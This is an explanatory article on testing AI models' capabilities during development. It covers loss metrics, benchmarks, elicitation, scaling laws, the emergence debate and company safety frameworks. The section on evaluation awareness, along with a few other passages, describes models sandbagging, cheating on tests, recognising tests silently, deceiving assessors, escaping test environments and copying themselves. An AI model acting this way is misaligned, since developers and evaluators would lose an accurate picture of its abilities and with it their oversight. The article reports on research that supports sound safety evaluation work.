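# Testing how capable an AI model is becoming during development: the case for it, the disputes among labs and their staff, and how promises to test are enforced

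## What a capability test measures, and when it can be run

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests both during and after training, because a model can be useful or dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. Many of the tests cover ordinary skills such as programming or mathematics. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could cause grave harm, such as helping a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers separately test how a model tends to behave, because a model that refuses every request for help with a poison may still contain the knowledge of how to make one.

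### From pretraining to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer feeds in an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). After the model predicts each token, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct one more probable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well needs fewer bits to store it. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

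Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after some fine-tuning on example answers. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. In Raschka's (2026) rough division, from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training (everything done to the weights afterwards) gives the model access to that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and files) lets the model apply it. The company's staff may then start using the model in their work, and the company may later release it to the public.

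A developer can test a model before this process ends. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way, and staff can examine any of them. During pretraining, a checkpoint shows little beyond how well the model predicts text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from an association of large AI developers, cautions that a standard set of test questions may not be informative before fine-tuning. Task scores are more informative during post-training, but the model is still changing then. To work around this, some developers were exploring ways to test one checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measures to confirm that later training has not changed the model much. The Forum considered these techniques not yet reliable.

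How early a test has to happen depends on the danger. A criminal with few resources generally needs a public product, so tests for that kind of misuse can wait until shortly before release. Other dangers can arise earlier and need earlier tests. A model might take unanticipated actions on its own while the company is using it internally, or deceive the people assessing it, and a well-resourced adversary might steal the weights during training. A developer also can't treat the last test before release as final, because outsiders keep finding new prompts and tools, which may months later bring out an ability that nobody could get from the model at launch.

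### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the measurement available earliest. The tester runs the model over a text, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages over all N tokens and reverses the sign:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. Suppose a short passage has three tokens to predict and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so L = ln(10)/3 ≈ 0.768, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among 2.15 candidates. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because loss is logarithmic, a fall of only 0.1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities on the right tokens has risen by about 10.5%.

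The model must not have trained on the text, or memorisation would be mistaken for skill. The text also has to stay the same from one model to the next. The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 follow this design. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes 13 models scored on one fixed, held-out sample of the company's own code.

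Comparing one company's figures with another's is much harder. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores shift with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. For example, suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.25. If the word is a single token, the loss on it is 1.39. If another tokenizer splits the word in two and the model gives each half a probability of 0.5, the model still predicts the whole word equally well, with a probability of 0.25, but the average loss per token is now 0.69.

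Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Because pretraining loss is an average over thousands of tokens, it also does not show which abilities have improved. Measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text narrows this down somewhat, and the Frontier Model Forum lists it among the early signals that developers can follow throughout training.

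### Scores on tasks, and tests for dangerous abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench contains real problems from software projects. Automated benchmarks take days at most, and sometimes a developer only needs to compare the new model with an older one. For example, if the new model does consistently worse on biology than a model the company has already judged safe to release, the company may end its biological risk assessment there.

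A benchmark can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one when both score near the top of its scale. By early 2025 o3 had scored 87.7% on the hardest portion of GPQA, where experts with doctorates scored 69.7%, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then seeking proposals for harder tests. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into an index, which produces scores like 127 and 149. The points on such an index depend on the statistical model behind it, so nobody can convert a gain of 22 into an amount of real work, but the index can still show a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

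The cheapest way to test for dangerous abilities is again a set of questions. Some sets test specialised knowledge that an attacker would need, such as how to fix a virology experiment that has gone wrong, and compare the model's answers with those of professionals. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, knowledge alone overstates the danger because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. A high refusal rate, however, understates the danger if the few answers that get through are usable. Developers who want to measure ability address the first problem by keeping versions of the model with most of the refusals trained out, on the assumption that a determined user could get past the refusals anyway.

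Agent tasks come closer to real use. The tester gives the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and lets it work. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the goal is to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest tasks in Cybench, a collection of these exercises, take people days. Open Philanthropy still regarded Cybench as a test of a precursor, because it does not directly measure whether a model can discover serious flaws that nobody knew about. If a model fails at a step that experts consider indispensable to an attack, the developer has some evidence that it could not help with the whole attack, though the experts may have picked the wrong step. If the model passes, other obstacles may remain.

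The most direct evidence comes from trials with people. Organisers randomly divide novices into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary online resources, and ask both to carry out a harmless stand-in for part of a dangerous procedure, such as a laboratory technique relevant to engineering a pathogen. The difference in success between the groups is the model's uplift. A small trial may miss a real effect in the statistical noise. Trials can also overstate how much the model would help a real attacker, because the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clearly stated goal, which an attacker would have to find without help. These trials also cost so much that the Frontier Model Forum doubted whether running one for every model was feasible or even useful.

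### Effective compute

Because the best tests are slow and expensive, a developer needs a cheap way to decide which models should get them. One way is to count the arithmetic operations used in training and exempt models below a certain number, unless they have a specialised purpose (a model trained mainly on biological sequences, for instance). The raw count doesn't account for improvements in algorithms, so a measure called effective compute adjusts for them. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, then a run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method counts as 2 × 10²⁵ operations with the old one. Developers call such an improvement a compute multiplier.

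The adjustment may be large. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives one person's rough guess that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data contributing the rest. Effective compute is also an estimate, because finding the multiplier means comparing runs that use the old and new methods. Outsiders usually lack the figures to do this. OpenAI, for example, plotted its losses by date, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training computation, which would help show how much of the improvement came from scale alone. Even a precise figure would describe only what went into a model. A developer can use it to decide when a test is due, but someone still has to run the test to find out what the model can do.

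### Elicitation

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks when the testers use a plain prompt and no tools. With a better harness and several attempts at each task, the same model might solve 60. Elicitation is the effort to close this gap through prompting, tools or further training. When that effort is weak, the test result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation as a safeguard against underestimating what a model can do.

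Even a strong effort to elicit a model's abilities does not quite establish the limit of what it can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in its testing guidance (2024) that it is easy to get a misleading result without deliberate elicitation, and that even with some effort it remains unclear whether much stronger abilities would appear under other circumstances. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets of tokens to think with and repeated chances to resubmit an answer, but still presents its results as a conservative lower bound because it used a single harness and none of the more elaborate search strategies.

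How much effort testers need to put into elicitation depends on who might use the model. For a public product, they should compare their effort with that of a large number of users trying many different approaches. If someone could steal the weights, or employees could modify them, testers also have to allow for fine-tuning. METR (2024) observed that active elicitation also helps outside evaluators, because it makes it harder for a developer to game a test by adjusting the model to fail the particular tasks in it while keeping most of the underlying ability.

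A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the questions haven't leaked into the training data, because leaked questions can make the score overstate ability. Loss has the same weakness, but it largely avoids the problem of elicitation because it is calculated directly from the model's probabilities and doesn't depend on finding the right way to ask a question.

### Evaluation awareness

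Test results can also be inaccurate if a model recognises that it is being tested. The model might deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging, or use its knowledge of how tests work to cheat.

AI models' ability to recognise tests is well established. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Within each of the three commercial families in the study, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the study does not show how often a model would consider the question unprompted, or whether it would then behave differently.

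*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) draws the same distinction between recognising a test, saying so in the written reasoning, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights and found in every one an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test questions showed no sign of awareness in the text, and the strength of the signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss many cases in which the model has recognised one.

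They found that the signal was already present after pretraining in the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish checkpoints from several stages, and that it grew clearer with fine-tuning, so testing early does not avoid the problem. The problem has already prevented at least one assessment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge how well aligned a leading model was, because the model remarked too often on being tested for the results to be reliable.

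### Two senses of "able to test"

Developers' ability to test their models as they build them depends partly on having enough computing power, time, expert staff and sufficiently hard tests. They need these repeatedly because a capability evaluation is, as Open Philanthropy put it, closer to a snapshot than to a forecast, and the next checkpoint may differ in important ways. Outside evaluators also need access. Open Philanthropy reported in early 2025 that these evaluators already faced significant constraints, and it expected tighter security to make access harder.

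The other sense is permission. Developers cannot run some realistic tests because they would be illegal or plainly dangerous, such as having novices make an actual pathogen or letting a model attack a working power grid. Testers use less realistic proxies instead. Agent tasks routinely pose a milder version of the problem, because they let a model act, and a model that gets out of its test environment can act on other people's systems. A developer's own management can also permit or forbid testing. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused both the training and the evaluation of its top models that September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

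## 2020 to 2023: why developers began testing models before training ended

By 2020, developers of language models could forecast how far a larger training run would lower the loss, but not what the resulting model would be able to do. As training runs grew and researchers began to worry about abilities such as hacking, this uncertainty became a central reason to test models during development.

### Scaling laws

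The forecasts rest on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources that go into training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) on text from web pages. Loss fell along a power law, which means that multiplying a resource by some factor always shrank the loss by the same proportion. For training computation C, spent as efficiently as possible, the formula is

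L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough data to train them, multiplies it by 0.95.

These gains were small but very regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the model's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, made little difference. So a developer could train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

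A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) called it paradoxical that models' loss was predictable but their specific capabilities were not. One of its examples was three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A developer who had seen only the two smaller models would have had little reason to expect the third to add reliably.

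### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an attempt to forecast GPT-4's loss and some of its skills. To forecast the loss, OpenAI's staff used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the amount of computation and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. They fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. They made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without looking at any partial results, and it came very close to the final loss. They used the company's own code as the test text, and OpenAI did so again in November 2026, when it proposed loss as a basis for limiting development.

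Forecasting a skill took more work. HumanEval is a benchmark of programming problems in which the model writes short Python functions, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI's staff took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, and found that the result roughly followed a power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

As computation grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates approach 100%. This time the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The staff set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered their forecasts before training ended. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest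 problems.

The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so the fit could include only problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore cannot forecast a skill that the small models lack altogether, and a new dangerous ability might be such a skill. Trends can also reverse. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did well.

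In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI wrote that accurate forecasts of future capabilities were important for safety, and hoped that developers would routinely register them before large training runs. But the report's forecasts covered only the model's loss and its performance on programming problems. People had to test GPT-4 to find out whether it could help with cyberattacks or copy itself to other computers. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, ran the self-copying tests before the model's wider release.

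### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers disagreed about how surprising the new abilities were. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³.

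The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google then trained PaLM, which had a similar architecture, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it clearly beat chance. GPT-3's developers had seen no improvement with size and misjudged what more scale would do.

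In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring produced many of the jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the grader gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The table shows how p⁵ changes as p rises.

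| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right, out of five | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 95% |

The values in the middle column rise steadily, while those in the right-hand column start near zero and then rise sharply. The calculation treats digits as independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge they are not, but the results resemble the published curves. They then rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong digits, and the scores improved gradually instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict rule. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit.

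Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence of bigger models being more than the sum of their parts. In the paper, he and his colleagues are more careful, and write that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

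Changing the scoring rule also can't settle the matter for a developer worried about danger. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. In many dangerous tasks, a small error can likewise ruin the result. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps, with no chance to retry, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attacks. At 95% per step, it will finish about 36%. Even if the model improves gradually at each step, the developer may be surprised by how quickly the attacks begin to work. Schaeffer's result does suggest measuring the individual steps as well as the final outcome.

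### What later work found

Research since then has supported parts of both positions. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) used scores that give partial credit and still found jumps on two widely used sets of exam questions. The jumps came when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, regardless of model size. However, Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

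Zhao and colleagues (2026), also in that survey, may explain some of the disagreement. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points, on tasks such as counting. Near the size at which the skill appeared, the models split into a group that had learned it and a group that had not. The chance of learning the skill rose smoothly with size, but any single run could look like a sudden breakthrough. If large models behave the same way, even a perfect forecast would give only the probability that a run produces an ability, and the developer would have to test the model to find out whether it did.

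Attempts to predict task scores directly from pretraining have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option. A model that puts 30% on the right answer will choose it if the other three options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 40%.

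Loss is a better guide to capability when developers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity, even if they differ in size or architecture. But developers often change the data between models, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in how well they perform tasks.

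Training after pretraining also makes it harder to predict a model's capabilities from its pretraining computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models to estimate the score that the best ones reach for a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also held for newer ones. On difficult mathematics, the score attainable with the same amount of pretraining kept rising over time, so a developer who relied on the old curve would have underestimated later models.

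The most promising forecasting method so far works even when small models score zero on a benchmark. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the questions easier by showing the model part of a worked solution. With enough help even weak models get some answers right, and accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow. The paper fits one curve to model size and amount of help together, then uses it to forecast a large model's score without help. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, its forecast for a model trained with 10²³ was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. The usual method's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

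The researchers hope safety teams will use such forecasts to anticipate dangerous capabilities. But they tested the method on mathematics and exam questions, and it needs a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints. A developer may have neither for an attack that nobody has carried out.

### The argument for testing throughout development

In May 2023, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits set out the case for building tests into the whole process. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, reason roughly as follows:

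1. Training gives general-purpose models abilities that their developers neither intended nor foresaw.
2. Some of these abilities could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, if a person misuses the model or the model itself acts against its developers' intentions.
3. To prevent that harm, developers need to know about the abilities when they decide whether to train a model, whether to release it and how securely to guard it.
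4. Testing a model is one of the main ways to learn what it can do.

Because these decisions come at different times, developers need test results for each one. Before a large run, they should test earlier and smaller models and try to forecast the new model's results. During the run, they should repeat the dangerous-capability evaluations regularly. They should test again before release, and also before their own staff use the model widely, since a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into the company's software. Testing continues after release, and developers should test any update that could add risk.

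The claim about unforeseen abilities is well supported, whoever was right about emergence. Even if all abilities grow smoothly under some ideal measurement, developers did not have that measurement in advance. The claim about extreme harm had much less direct evidence in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues cite a survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but this is only evidence of researchers' opinions, and very few tests at the time covered risks on that scale.

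One reason to test a model during training is that harm can occur before release, for example if someone steals the weights. Early testing also lets a developer that finds a problem pause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Later tests may be misleading, because after safety training a model may no longer show what the base model could do.

### If tests miss an ability, or nobody acts on them

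Shevlane and colleagues themselves list ways that testing can fail. Researchers had been using GPT-3 for many months before they discovered that asking it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers, so a test during those months would have underestimated its abilities. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Bowman and Schiefer describe the same problem from inside Anthropic. When the interviewer asked how confident a team could be that a model lacked an ability after trying hard and failing to elicit it, Bowman answered, "Not very." Schiefer added that the people who knew best how to draw out a model's abilities worked for the company that built it, which made independent testing harder.

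A clean result from an imperfect test is still informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 3%. If the developer keeps its safeguards, it has gained information without reducing safety. If it would otherwise have restricted every model but now lifts restrictions on those that pass, the test has increased the danger. Imperfect tests therefore support the argument for testing only if developers treat a pass as partial evidence and keep other protections in place.

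Repeated testing can weaken the tests. Questions can leak into the training data, though keeping some tests private helps reduce this. Shevlane and colleagues worry that developers will also keep discarding the training methods whose models fail, and over many rounds might end up favouring methods that produce models good at hiding problems from testers. Private tests do less to prevent this.

The argument is weaker still if a developer will train and release the model whatever the score, because a test reduces harm only by changing what someone does. The paper recommends delaying or pausing training when results are sufficiently worrying, and it advises companies not to promise customers and investors a fixed release date. It also calls for outside auditors and for regulators who could eventually withhold approval for risky runs. In 2023 these were recommendations, and competition gave companies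 a reason to ignore them.

Publishing the results could prompt others to act, such as a regulator or a rival about to make the same mistake. Rivals could also learn from the results that they were falling behind, and hurry. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers tell one another only when a model passes a high capability threshold, and share the details after release.

### Whether measuring an ability also advances it

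An early objection to dangerous-capability evaluations was that they help create the abilities they are supposed to detect. A criminal could use the same elicitation techniques as the testers. A dataset of questions about weapons can be used to train a model. A published result may show a government that a new kind of cyberattack is possible and worth paying for. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge these hazards and the risk of harming outsiders during a test. They compare deliberately training dangerous models for research to gain-of-function experiments, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

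Forecasting, too, can help developers both build stronger models and anticipate dangers. OpenAI developed its forecasting methods for GPT-4 mainly because the training run was too large for extensive trial and error, so good predictions helped it build a stronger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues say their hints can help developers optimise models for particular tasks and help safety teams spot dangers early.

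Supporters of testing reply that an ability exists whether or not anyone has measured it. GPT-3 could already benefit from step-by-step prompts months before anyone tried them. If the developer does not look for a dangerous ability, a user may find it first, after the model is public and its weights may be impossible to recall.

This is a good answer to the objection against measuring a finished model, but it works less well for fine-tuning that adds new skills, since the model did not have them before the test. It also doesn't justify publishing the methods, because an ability that only a few experts can bring out is less dangerous than one that anybody can use. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping prompts, datasets and detailed results private, but outsiders then have less evidence for judging the quality of the tests.

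## 2023 to 2025: company promises to test at set intervals, and staff complaints of rushed tests

Within a year of Shevlane and colleagues' paper calling for testing throughout development, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework setting out which dangerous abilities the company would test for and what it would do if it found them. All three frameworks included a rule on how often to test. The rules were voluntary, and each company judged its own compliance and could rewrite its rule. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had dropped their fixed intervals and Anthropic had loosened its own. Over the same period, employees and outside testers complained that OpenAI was rushing pre-release tests.

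### The first three rules

Anthropic (2023) published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-2 models may show early signs of dangerous abilities, but not reliably enough to add much risk. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

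Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without another large run. It would measure effective compute by tracking something like the model's loss on a test text. So Anthropic was already using loss in 2023 to decide when to test, though not to decide whether a model was dangerous. If a test showed warning signs before the next level's safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and study the risk. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

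OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, set a shorter interval. OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including every time effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. It would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. With safeguards in place, a model had to rate medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further.

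Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The company said only that it was "aiming" to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It hoped to have the framework in operation by early 2025.

### How much a model can change between tests

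If a developer's effective compute rose 64-fold over several models, OpenAI's rule would require six tests, at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the starting level. Anthropic's would require three, at 4, 16 and 64 times, and Google DeepMind's would require two, at 6 and 36 times. The next test under Google DeepMind's rule would not be due until 216 times, so the final model would have about 1.8 times the effective compute of the last one tested.

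| Company | Rise between tests | Tests in a 64-fold rise | Fall in loss between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 6 | 3.4% |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 3 | 6.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 2 | 8.6% |

These counts leave out the rules that require tests at set time intervals. If the rise took 18 months, testing every three months would add as many as six test dates for Anthropic, and Google DeepMind's rule for fine-tuning could also add some.

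The last column uses the 2020 scaling law for training computation. Even when the fall looks small, a particular skill can improve a great deal over the same interval. For example, the jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition took only about 13 times as much computation, since OpenAI trained both GPT-3 models on the same amount of text. Between those two models, OpenAI's rule would have required a developer to stop and test three times, while Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's would have required it only once.

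Anthropic tried to allow for growth between tests with a safety buffer. It wanted its tests to trigger a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning threshold at one test, and its effective compute would grow fourfold by the next. It would then be at about two thirds of the dangerous level, so the warning would still come in time. Training could continue while staff completed the tests, because the model's effective compute would have to grow another 1.5-fold to reach the dangerous level.

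Google DeepMind used the same factor of six for its testing interval and its minimum buffer. A model that tested just below the alarm at D/6 would therefore reach D when the next test was due. The company would have had no time to run that test unless it set the alarm earlier than its framework required.

To create the buffer, Anthropic designed its tests to err on the side of raising an alarm. Its draft test for self-copying consisted of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm. A model with only a 10% chance of success on each try would pass a given task about 65% of the time, so even a weak and unreliable ability would probably trigger the alarm.

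But nobody knew whether a 50% score on these tasks corresponded to a sixfold margin. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that the scheme assumes a gap in computation between the warning signs and the dangerous ability, and that developers test often enough to catch the signs within that gap. They argue that developers have no way to predict the size of the gap or even whether there is one. The warning signs and the dangerous ability might both come from some third improvement and appear together.

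Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that a test in the middle of training may underestimate what the finished model can do, because the model has not yet been through all its fine-tuning and its performance may not rise steadily with computation. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning before each such test and relied on the buffer to cover any remaining underestimate.

### How later versions changed the intervals

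Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the fourfold threshold but changed how it was used. Staff would first quickly assess whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be fully tested. A model met that standard if automated tests in risky areas showed a rise equivalent to four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary. The calendar interval had doubled from three months to six, and the timing rule no longer mentioned the middle of a training run.

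The same revision made the standard of proof stricter. Anthropic now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped fixed multiples. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the timing rules in force that December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised in April, covered every frontier model the company planned to release and any AI agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially advanced what such systems could do. OpenAI would test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggested the model might pose a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework tied full risk assessments to a model's first public release and to later versions with meaningful new capabilities. Google DeepMind might also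 run automated benchmarks when a stage of training finished.

The new rules have some advantages over a fixed multiple of computation, which can waste expensive tests on a model far from any threshold and does not capture every gain from better fine-tuning. Anthropic used calendar time to account for those gains because it could not measure them. A company might also treat a precise rule as a box to tick. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, warned that requirements are easy to satisfy on paper in a way that defeats their purpose.

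The disadvantage is that a full test is now due only after a developer suspects a dangerous ability or notices a meaningful change. Forecasts of specific abilities were still unreliable in 2025, and a doubling rule would have required a test even when nobody expected to find anything. The older rules were also easier to check, at least for staff who could see the figures for effective compute. Anthropic rewrote its framework again in 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the result as the framework's most significant update yet.

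### The Seoul commitments

Governments had meanwhile persuaded more companies to make promises. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 had agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and Naver, China's Zhipu.ai, and the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute.

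*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government, commits the companies to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

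The words "as appropriate" left each company to decide whether to test during training. The text sets no testing interval, and a company that tested only shortly before release could argue that it had kept its commitment. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

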